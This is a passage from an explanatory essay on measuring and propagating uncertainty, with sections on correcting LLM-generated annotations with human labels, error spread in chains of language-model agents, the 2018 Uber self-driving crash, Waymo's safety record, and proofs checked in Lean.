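| Design-based supervised learning | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.26 | 4.09 |

Human labels alone gave an error of 5.23 for hate speech (300 labels) and 5.19 for protests (450 labels). On both datasets, prediction-powered inference did worse than human labels alone when it used hard labels, which fits the results of Baumann and colleagues, but better when it used probabilities. Using probabilities instead of hard labels improved both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning in all nine combinations of model and dataset. With design-based supervised learning, probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by roughly 6–12% on two datasets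 and by less on hate speech.

The model alone did best on the protest data, but a researcher can't know this without human labels to compare. On the third dataset, which covers opinion in news sentences, the uncorrected probabilities from Qwen3-32B had an error of 16.8 points, compared with 12.4 for human labels alone. Having people label more texts also reduces the error of a corrected estimate, but not the bias of uncorrected labels.

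Researchers can also use human labels more efficiently. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that sends people more of the texts whose human label is hard to predict, and lets researchers stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Its confidence intervals remain valid even if researchers keep checking them and stop at a convenient moment, which would make ordinary intervals unreliable. On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. For studies with a fixed sample, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels are needed to detect an effect of a given size.

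### How firm the human anchor is

These corrections all move the result towards what the human annotators would have said, so they can't remove the annotators' own errors. Chew and Williams address a common case where two annotators label each sampled text and an expert decides the final label for only some of the texts. Their method uses the expert's decisions to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations, this reduced the error by 10–17% compared with using only the texts the expert had decided.

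Other methods need few expert labels or none. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines at least three imperfect sets of labels, from people or models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses repeated labels from a model, plus 50 known answers in one version. It got narrower intervals than prediction-powered inference on simulated data that matched its assumptions about how errors arise, but prediction-powered inference doesn't need those assumptions.

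Even careful human labels depend on how researchers ask for them. Reiter and colleagues compared five versions of a labelling task that earlier researchers had given to people, all using the same 3,000 tweets. The share of tweets marked as offensive or hateful typically varied by about 3 points between versions, roughly half the variation between language-model setups. A correction based on one version would carry over that version's interpretation of "offensive", and its margin of error would not include the variation between versions.

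## Chains of language-model agents

An agent is a language model with an assigned role, such as finding figures or writing a report, and often with tools such as a search engine. In a chain of agents, each agent's text becomes the next agent's input, and each step can make an error harder to recognise. In the simplest chain, each agent receives only the previous agent's text, not the original documents, and nothing in that text shows how reliable each statement is or what anyone has checked.

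### Four steps at 95%

Suppose four agents work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and no agent corrects an earlier one, the chain is right 81.5% of the time (0.95⁴). With twenty such agents, the figure drops to 36%.

*Maat* (2026), a paper on checks between agents, accepts this calculation only as intuition, because later agents reuse what earlier ones wrote. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin flip to show how far off it can be. Suppose each of two steps succeeds on only one side of the coin, so each is right half the time. If both succeed on heads, the chain is also right half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the chain is never right. Multiplying gives 25% in both cases. For four agents that are each right 95% of the time, the chain's true success rate can be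 anywhere from 80%, if they never fail on the same case, to 95%, if they always fail together.

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact chance that every step succeeds if each rate is calculated only from runs in which all earlier steps succeeded. This rate is often higher than the step's overall success rate, because a run that has gone well is less likely to contain a hidden error. Lin and colleagues measured the difference with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, doing simulated household tasks. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the overall rates gave a 49% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, but the agent did so in 62% of cases.

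The assumption that agents never correct errors was also wrong. In 60% of the runs that contained an error, the agent later got back to where it had been before its first mistake. But only 10% of these runs succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps the agent had spent recovering.

An agent that receives only text from another agent lacks the feedback available in a simulated house, where an agent can at least see that a drawer is still closed.

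### A false figure in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that answer questions about companies' accounts. A researcher extracts figures from the filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a 300–500-word report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's output for 140 questions, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

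They illustrate the process with a slightly smaller error:

1. The researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the correct figure is $63.1 billion.
2. The analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3% in a year.
3. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions.
4. The reviewer approves the report as a well-structured analysis with sound reasoning.

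After the first step, anyone with the filing could find the error by looking up one number, but checking the 8.3% rise takes two numbers and a calculation. In the example, costs the year before were about $65.7 billion, so the correct figure shows a fall of about 4%. The writer has explained a rise that didn't happen, and the reviewer can't discover this because all the sentences in the report agree with each other.

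Singh and Pawar measured how detection changes along the chain by applying two methods to the text after each step. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers in the text with the correct values.

| Text written by | Judge detects | Number comparison detects | At least one detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
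| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline happens before the text reaches the reviewer, who mainly edits. Part of the decline may be harmless, because neither method can detect a figure that the writer has left out. In a later experiment with a different model, about a third of the planted figures had disappeared from the text by the third step, even without any checking.

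Comparing numbers still found two thirds of the errors in the final text, and even the writer's sentence about Boeing contains the $71.2 billion figure. Singh and Pawar's argument that rewriting destroys the information needed to verify the original claim is therefore too strong for many errors.

### Checks at every handover

The later experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three versions of the chain: one with no checks, one with a number comparison after the last agent, and one with the same comparison at each of the three handovers. When a check at a handover found a wrong figure, it added a note with a correction for the next agent.

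| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survive | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than having one. Their experiment can't establish this, because the final check could flag errors but not correct them. It could not have changed any report, so the small improvement from 60.7% to 58.4% must be variation between runs. A fair comparison would let the final check send the report back with corrections. The previous table is better evidence for checking early, since the number comparison found 92% of the errors after the first step and 67% after the last.

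The checks also relied on comparing figures with known correct values. A company running such a chain would usually have the filings but not those values, so its check could confirm that a number appears in the filing but would not catch one copied from the wrong year or line.

The models in these experiments are well behind today's best, which would probably detect more. Singh and Pawar tried several models as judges of the researcher's text, and detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. But a better model can't recognise every false figure without the source. Qwen3.5 caught 98% of the false percentages, many of which were implausible, but only 86% of the false dollar amounts. The test did not include errors of less than 5%, which would look even more plausible.

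Quality scores fell slightly with checks at every handover. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The score measured only whether a report was consistent, so a consistent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

Singh and Pawar also tried to predict the share of planted errors that would survive all three checks by multiplying the checks' miss rates. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, which gives a prediction of 10.6%, compared with the measured 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to figures that had changed format, for example through rounding.

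A more basic problem is that the checks tended to miss the same errors. Together they caught 76.9% of the errors, only five errors more than the first check caught alone. If they had missed errors independently, they would have caught 89%. Nearly every error the second and third checks found was one that the first had already flagged and the next agent had failed to remove.

The 89.3% miss rate is also a poor measure of how hard an error is to spot in prose, because it counts errors that were no longer in the text as missed. Only about a quarter of the planted figures remained in the writer's text, and the third check caught more than 40% of those. A late check is therefore more useful than the rate suggests, although the first check clearly caught the most errors.

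### Adding up inherited risk

When no correct values are available, a system can estimate how likely each agent's output is to be wrong. Methods for single answers, such as token probabilities or stated confidence, miss an important risk, which is that the agent's input may already contain an error. An agent that accurately copies a false figure may still receive a high confidence score.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, add the risk that an agent inherits. Their method assumes that an output is right only if the agent makes no error of its own and accepts no error from the messages it received. For each message, it multiplies the sender's risk by the receiver's acceptance, a number between 0 and 1 that the receiving model reports for how far it relied on the message. The risk of the new output is then

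1 − (1 − own risk) × (1 − acceptance × sender's risk) × …

with one factor in the last part for every message.

In one test, agents were asked how many hours each of four painters worked if they painted for 3/8 of a day, every day, for three weeks. The answer is 9 hours × 21 days = 189 hours. Two agents wrongly divided this by four and got 47.25, while a third got it right. A fourth agent, the summariser, chose 47.25.

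| Agent | Answer | Own risk | Summariser's acceptance | Inherited risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Science | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Code | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The summariser's own risk was only 0.10. The formula gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469, which is a much better warning. A program that rejects answers only when the risk exceeds 0.5 would still accept this one.

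The tests covered maths problems, medical exam questions and programming tasks, with four models and three ways of connecting the agents. For agents in the middle of a chain, the method improved the area under the ROC curve by 6.1% on average. With Qwen3-8B answering medical questions in sequence, the area rose from 0.60 to 0.79 when the method started from the model's stated confidence, but it fell in a few other settings. A second measure, which is higher when a method discards wrong outputs before correct ones, rose by 48% on average. This figure makes the improvement look larger than it is because many starting values were close to zero. For example, a rise from 0.064 to 0.120 counts as a gain of 88%.

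The reported acceptance predicted how often errors spread. When a sender was wrong, the receiver repeated the error in 5% of cases at the lowest acceptance levels and in 97% at the highest. The formula is weaker where it assumes that errors in different messages are independent. The maths and science agents made the same mistake, perhaps for the same reason, but the formula counts it as two separate risks. The formula also can't lower an agent's risk below the agent's own estimate, however many other reliable agents support the answer.

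*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with a method called IE-Prop. A small trained network takes the sender's message and the receiver's reply and produces two adjustments to the receiver's risk, one for if the sender was right and one for if it was wrong. IE-Prop averages the two, weighted by the sender's estimated risk, and adds the result to the receiver's own score. These calculations use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so the resulting probability always stays between 0 and 1.

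Suppose a receiver's own score is −1, which corresponds to a risk of 27%, and the sender has a 40% risk of being wrong. If the receiver simply adopted the message, the adjustment might be −0.5 if the sender is right and +2 if it is wrong. The weighted average is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.5, so the score rises to −0.5 and the risk to 38%. If the reply shows that the receiver found and fixed a mistake, the adjustment might be −0.5 in both cases, so the score falls to −1.5 and the risk to 18%.

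In tests with small Qwen3 models, IE-Prop won 46 of 54 comparisons against a similar network that read only the last agent's text, and its area under the curve was about 0.05 higher on average. When agents worked in sequence, following risk along the whole chain added 0.024 compared with using only the immediate sender's own risk. PropUQ-MAS did better in some settings. For example, on maths problems with the largest model and agents in sequence, it reached 0.78 and IE-Prop reached 0.72 when both used the spread of token probabilities.

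PropUQ-MAS needs no training and can update its estimate while the agents are working, so a system could use it to stop a doubtful chain early. IE-Prop needs past runs with known correct answers, and Ganguly and colleagues designed it for finished runs. It can help decide which reports a person should read or which runs to repeat.

### Predicting where an error will spread

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, describe a method for finding which agents let errors through before a chain is put to use. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and measure how much each agent's input and output change. From many such pairs, they estimate a multiplier for each agent. If one agent passes on 0.8 of a change and the next passes on 0.5 of what it receives, a planted error of size 1 reaches the end with size 0.4. Where an error can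 take several routes to the final answer, the method adds up what arrives by each route. The full version uses tables of multipliers, because one kind of error, such as a false fact, can cause another kind further on.

The researchers tested the method with three Qwen models and six ways of connecting agents. They ranked the test conditions by how much the method predicted a planted error would affect the final answer, then compared this with the measured ranking. The rank correlation was about 0.84, versus 0.47 for a formula that predicted the final effect directly from the planted error. The method's predictions of the size of the effect were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the direct formula's 0.25 to 0.26. The method is therefore more useful for deciding which agent to check first than for estimating how much damage an error will do.

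The method also helped with repairs. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function in each workflow, then restored only one agent's instructions. Using the method to choose that agent raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, compared with 32% for an intact system. In another test, they used the method to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than without documents, and the amount of text processed rose by 16%.

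Their experiments also show that errors don't always grow as they pass between agents. A factual error planted in one agent's input lowered the accuracy of the final answers by only about 2 to 4 points on average, compared with 16 to 27 points when the same error was in the input that all agents shared. Other agents can often make up for one agent's mistake, but not if they all start from the same false fact. In Singh and Pawar's chain, all the later work depended on the researcher's figures, so an error in those figures was much like an error in shared input.

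### Agents' estimates of their own success

The simplest way to monitor a chain would be to ask the agent at every step how likely it is to succeed. Lin and colleagues did this in the household tasks, which allowed up to 50 steps. The table shows the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| | First 10 steps | Last 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −12 | +42 |
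| Llama 3.1 8B | +30 | +83 |

Both models became far too optimistic late in a run, when a warning would matter most. Most runs that last this long fail, but the agents' estimates didn't reflect that. An average over all steps can hide the problem, because Qwen's early pessimism partly cancels its late optimism.

For comparison, the researchers predicted success from the step number alone. This rule had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 for Qwen's runs, compared with 0.53 for the agent's own estimates. For Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29, so the runs it was more confident about were more likely to fail. Recalibration can't correct such a ranking. When the researchers recalibrated Llama's estimates, the calibration error fell almost to zero, but only because nearly every run received the same low probability.

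The result depends on the task. On short research questions, which took about three steps, the confidence estimates of a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked its runs better than the step number did. The model was still overconfident at every step, by 25 points early on and by 61 points late in the longest runs, although only 13 estimates came from that late stage. Anyone planning to use an agent's estimates to stop doubtful runs should first check that they rank runs better than the step number does on the same kind of task.

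### What to hand over

Many of these difficulties arise because the agents pass on plain text. A handover could instead keep each claim together with the information that the next agent or a checking program needs. For the Boeing report, it might look like this:

| | Researcher's figure | Analyst's percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Cost of goods sold, with unit and year | Change in cost from one year to the next |
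| Source | Page and line in the filing | Both yearly figures and the formula |
| Confidence | That the figure is the right one in the filing | That both figures and the calculation are right |
| Checked | Number appears on that line | Calculation repeated, figures not looked up again |

With this record, a program could repeat the analyst's calculation and trace each figure back to the filing, even after the writer had put it into a sentence. The record labels each confidence score with what it refers to, as Xia and colleagues recommend, so that readers don't mistake confidence in a number for confidence in the writer's explanation of it. Singh and Pawar did not test structured handovers, so it is unknown how much such handovers would reduce surviving errors.

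The check at the handover between agents has to cover the contract's rules as well as the message's format. *Maat* points out that a message can have all the right fields and still contain a price or an insurance payout that breaks the contract. Ordinary code can apply many of these rules, without another language model that might share the first one's mistakes.

Adding more checks has drawbacks. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a benchmark of six kinds of check for language-model output. Voting between several answers and asking a model to correct itself held back doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Fixed rules did better than paid models, and the quality of the first extraction limited how many usable records the chain could deliver.

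Suppose a chain extracts 1,000 records, of which 800 are right. A check withholds 150 of the wrong records and 50 of the right ones. Accuracy among the remaining 800 rises from 80% to 94%, but the number of correct records falls from 800 to 750. A second check might raise accuracy further while withholding more correct records. Unlike the checks, better extraction at the start would raise the number of correct records above 800. A person using the output can look up the figures missing from the 200 withheld records, but a program built to receive 1,000 records needs a rule for gaps, or it may treat a missing cost as zero.

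## Driverless cars, from detecting an object to braking

The programs in a driverless car also form a chain, but they pass on their results many times a second, so nobody can check each handover. A typical chain has these steps:

1. *Sensors* measure the surroundings. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser light, and radar does so with radio waves.
2. *Detection* finds objects in these measurements and gives each one a label, such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian".
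3. *Tracking* links detections of the same object over time, which gives its speed and direction.
4. *Prediction* uses the label and the track to estimate where the object will go in the next few seconds.
5. *Planning* chooses a path and speed for the car that avoid the predicted paths.
6. *Control* turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

Detection will never be perfect, so the National Academies argue that the car's best action depends on how uncertain the detection is. If the car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and get a better view. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should keep well away from it. The planner can do this only if the earlier steps pass on their uncertainty along with their results.

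### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The first three columns below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The last column roughly calculates how hard the car would have had to brake to stop before reaching the pedestrian, based on its speed and distance from her.

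| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.1 |
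| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions.

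The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the car could not stop in time without braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s². The software then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the crash was still unavoidable within the braking limit, and in such cases the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, not to brake hard to soften the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

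Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and reaching 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking within these limits from 1.2 seconds before the collision would have reduced the impact speed to between 31 and 35 mph. With the faster build-up Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s, but the car had already lost most of its chance to stop before the emergency began.

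### A label without its doubt

Two of the woman's positions would have been enough to predict the collision. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the edge of the median. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the lane next to the car's, about 6 metres from the median. She had walked 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second. At that speed she would be 13 metres from the median when the car arrived, within the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres. The car could still have stopped with moderate braking, but the software had already discarded her first position.

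The changing labels were a sign that the classification was uncertain, but the prediction step used only the latest label. The NTSB describes no measure of uncertainty attached to that label. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every label led to a predicted path that stayed out of the car's lane, so the prediction did not require the planner to slow the car.

Suppose the planner had instead received a 10% probability that the object would enter the car's lane. If slowing down for nothing has a loss of 1 and hitting a person has a loss of at least 1,000, the cost rule gives a threshold of at most about 0.1%. Since 10% is far above that threshold, the car should have slowed down long before it could identify the object.

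Hard braking needs a higher threshold because it can also cause crashes. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit them from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking. A planner that receives the probability can ease off early and brake hard only when a collision becomes likely.

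A probability for each label would not have been enough. Even if the software had labelled her a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because she was away from a crosswalk. It could predict that she would cross only from her movement, and only if her label stayed the same. The planner therefore also needed an estimate of how uncertain her predicted path was.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when it can't prevent a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other situations, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

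### The operator as the last safeguard

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to react.

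But Uber had also made it harder for operators to watch the road. Its cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself, and people tend to pay less attention when they watch a working machine for a long time. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, which is similar to the automation bias found among radiologists. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

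The software gave the operator no warning when it began its one-second delay. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. This left the operator as the only safeguard during that second.

### Judging uncertainty by what the car does

Engineers usually test a detector's confidence scores on their own, for instance by measuring calibration. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue that an uncertainty score only has meaning through what the rest of the system does with it. Their first method sorts cases by how well the score matched the actual error, and in some tests by the surroundings too. It then adds up

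chance of a bad outcome = sum of (share of cases of each kind × chance of a bad outcome in that kind)

Engineers set a limit on the total rate of bad outcomes and work backwards to how often the detector must be well calibrated. Suppose the rate must stay below 5%. When the detector is well calibrated, bad outcomes occur in 2% of cases. When it is badly calibrated, they occur in 30% of cases if the next component is simple and 10% if it is more sophisticated. The detector can then be badly calibrated in no more than 11% of cases with the simple component, or 37% with the sophisticated one.

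The researchers found this pattern in a Boeing system that warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. A detector gives each possible vehicle a confidence score, and a tracker uses the scores to estimate whether the vehicle exists. The simplest score-based tracker used only the latest score, and its results worsened sharply as the detector's calibration error rose. The results of two trackers that used the average and variation of recent scores worsened much less.

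But using the scores did not always help. A tracker that ignored them missed more objects (21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best tracker that used them) but reported fewer that didn't exist. It also performed better when the researchers made the images brighter or darker. A better tracker can do little if the detector misses a vehicle entirely.

The second system was driving software, tested on recordings from Boston and Singapore. One component predicted the path of the nearest road user, and the planner responded to uncertainty either by keeping further away or by staying closer to the centre of its lane. The researchers measured uncertainty in two ways, by the spread around the most likely path and by how evenly the probability was divided between possible paths. Lower scores are better, and a planner that knew the road user's actual path would score zero.

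| Planner's response | Uncertainty measure | Overall driving cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Keeps further away | Spread around likeliest path | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Keeps further away | Division between paths | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Stays in lane | Spread around likeliest path | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Stays in lane | Division between paths | −0.19 | 8.28 |

Keeping further away from other road users improved overall driving with one measure and worsened it with the other. Staying in lane improved overall driving with both measures but brought the car closer to other road users, as measured by the safety cost. Testing only the prediction component would not have shown these effects.

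These results come from an extended version of the original conference paper. The conference paper tried each method on only one system, while the extended version applies every method to both. The extended version still treats each decision as a single pass through the chain, so it leaves out how slowing down would change what the sensors detect next, which is one of the main reasons to slow down.

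In 2025 the National Academies still found no general method for representing or calibrating uncertainty about complex predictions such as the paths of other road users. They also noted that machine-learning researchers mostly test the accuracy of components. But a road user's true path becomes known within seconds of the prediction, so driving software could keep recalibrating its predictions on the road.

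### How many miles are enough

Testing whole cars on public roads avoids the problem of judging components separately, but serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate requires driving an enormous distance.

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile, and the miles are independent. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If this is below 5%, then *n* miles without a death would be surprising for a car with that rate, and we can rule the rate out with 95% confidence. The boundary is where e^(−*pn*) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *pn* = 3.0, so

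*p* = 3 / *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than 1% (the rule of three).

In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. If each death counts as one fatal crash, showing that a driverless car is no worse takes 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. This is the best-known figure from *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Other goals require far more driving, in some cases hundreds of billions of miles, so Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't show that a car is safe before its release.

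The calculation also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same. Strictly, the mile count restarts with every software update that changes how the car drives. Few developers would keep their software unchanged for 275 million miles, and leaving known faults in place to complete the test would be dangerous.

### Simulation, test tracks and staged release

Developers can learn more from each test by focusing on difficult situations. The National Academies recommend a catalogue of every kind of situation a car may face, such as turning right across a crosswalk, with stricter accuracy targets where errors would do more harm.

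Simulation can test many variations of a single situation. For the NTSB's investigation, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the Tempe crash, changing the woman's walking speed and angle. With the emergency braking that Uber had switched off, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Tests on a closed track use the real sensors and brakes but cover far fewer variations. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the braking system would have helped.

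Neither method covers a situation that nobody thinks to include. Even when one team knows about a danger, another team's software can fail to account for it. Uber used dummies on a closed track to train its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators regularly met such people on the road. Its cars had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Yet the software couldn't assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk.

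In a staged release, a company starts with easier roads or lower speeds and expands as evidence builds up. This limits the harm from problems that earlier tests missed. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop with a maximum speed of 25 mph and put two people in each car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also expands in stages. By November 2026, it allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

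### Waymo's average and its freeway ban

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Chance variation in a count of 185 would only move the reduction between about 79% and 85%, so chance does not explain the difference.

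An error in the human comparison rate could matter more, because Waymo chose the method for estimating it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found fewer crashes than with human drivers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police.

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a 95% reduction, which implies only about three such crashes. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't establish whether there were fewer deaths, because the figure combines them with serious injuries. The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Waymo changed its software and expanded to more roads while covering it.

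On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had already halted them in California once that year because of safety problems, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California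 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The ban is compatible with the 82% figure because a count of injury crashes excludes cars that enter a closure without hitting anything, however dangerous the mistake. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page also compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, which provides little evidence about the cars' safety on freeways.

Even a situation that does cause crashes can have almost no effect on the average. Suppose one mile in 10,000, or 27,000 of the 270 million miles, involves some unusual hazard. Human drivers would have about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars had 20 times that rate, they would have about two. Waymo's total would rise from 185 to 187, and the reduction would still be 82%.

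The average is good evidence for someone deciding whether to take a driverless taxi across Phoenix, because such trips consist mostly of the kinds of driving it covers. But a regulator can't use it to judge whether the cars recognise a closed freeway lane, and would need to count the closures the cars have met instead of the miles they have driven. By the rule of three, the cars would have to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake to show that they enter no more than one in 1,000.

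The closures would have to differ from one another, because cars with the same software tend to repeat the same error. Three cars handling one closure correctly provide less evidence than correct handling of three separate closures. Collecting these cases on real roads would be slow, especially with cars barred from freeways. Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulations and closed tracks, and it would count only if the cones, signs and barriers there varied as much as on real roads.

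## Proofs and software checked by machine

Tests can show that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. In mathematics, and for some properties of software, a proof can cover every case. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a simple program can check it, so the model that wrote it doesn't have to be reliable. Lean's checking program, the kernel, compares every step with the rules of logic and accepts the theorem only if all the steps pass.

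### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

`theorem demo : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement, and `rfl` is the proof. The kernel accepts `rfl` if both sides are the same after it evaluates them. Lean defines addition by two rules, *a* + 0 = *a* and *a* + (*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b*) + 1. The kernel uses them to turn 2 + 2 into (2 + 1) + 1 and then into 4. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the kernel rejects the proof.

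A theorem can also cover infinitely many cases. The two rules don't directly give 0 + *n* = *n* for every whole number *n*, but a proof by induction takes only a few steps.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | First rule |
| Suppose 0 + *k* = *k* for some number *k* | Assumption |
| 0 + (*k* + 1) = (0 + *k*) + 1 | Second rule |
| (0 + *k*) + 1 = *k* + 1 | Assumption |

A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number it also holds for the next one, so it holds for every whole number from 0 up. A test could try only some of these numbers, such as the first million. The proof also allows no exceptions, unlike the statistical guarantees for robots, which permit a set share of errors.

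The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the steps, so a model can guess and retry any number of times. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove the theorem. The proof can be checked without anyone reading every line, but running the check can take a lot of memory. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that a mathematician ran out of memory when trying, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

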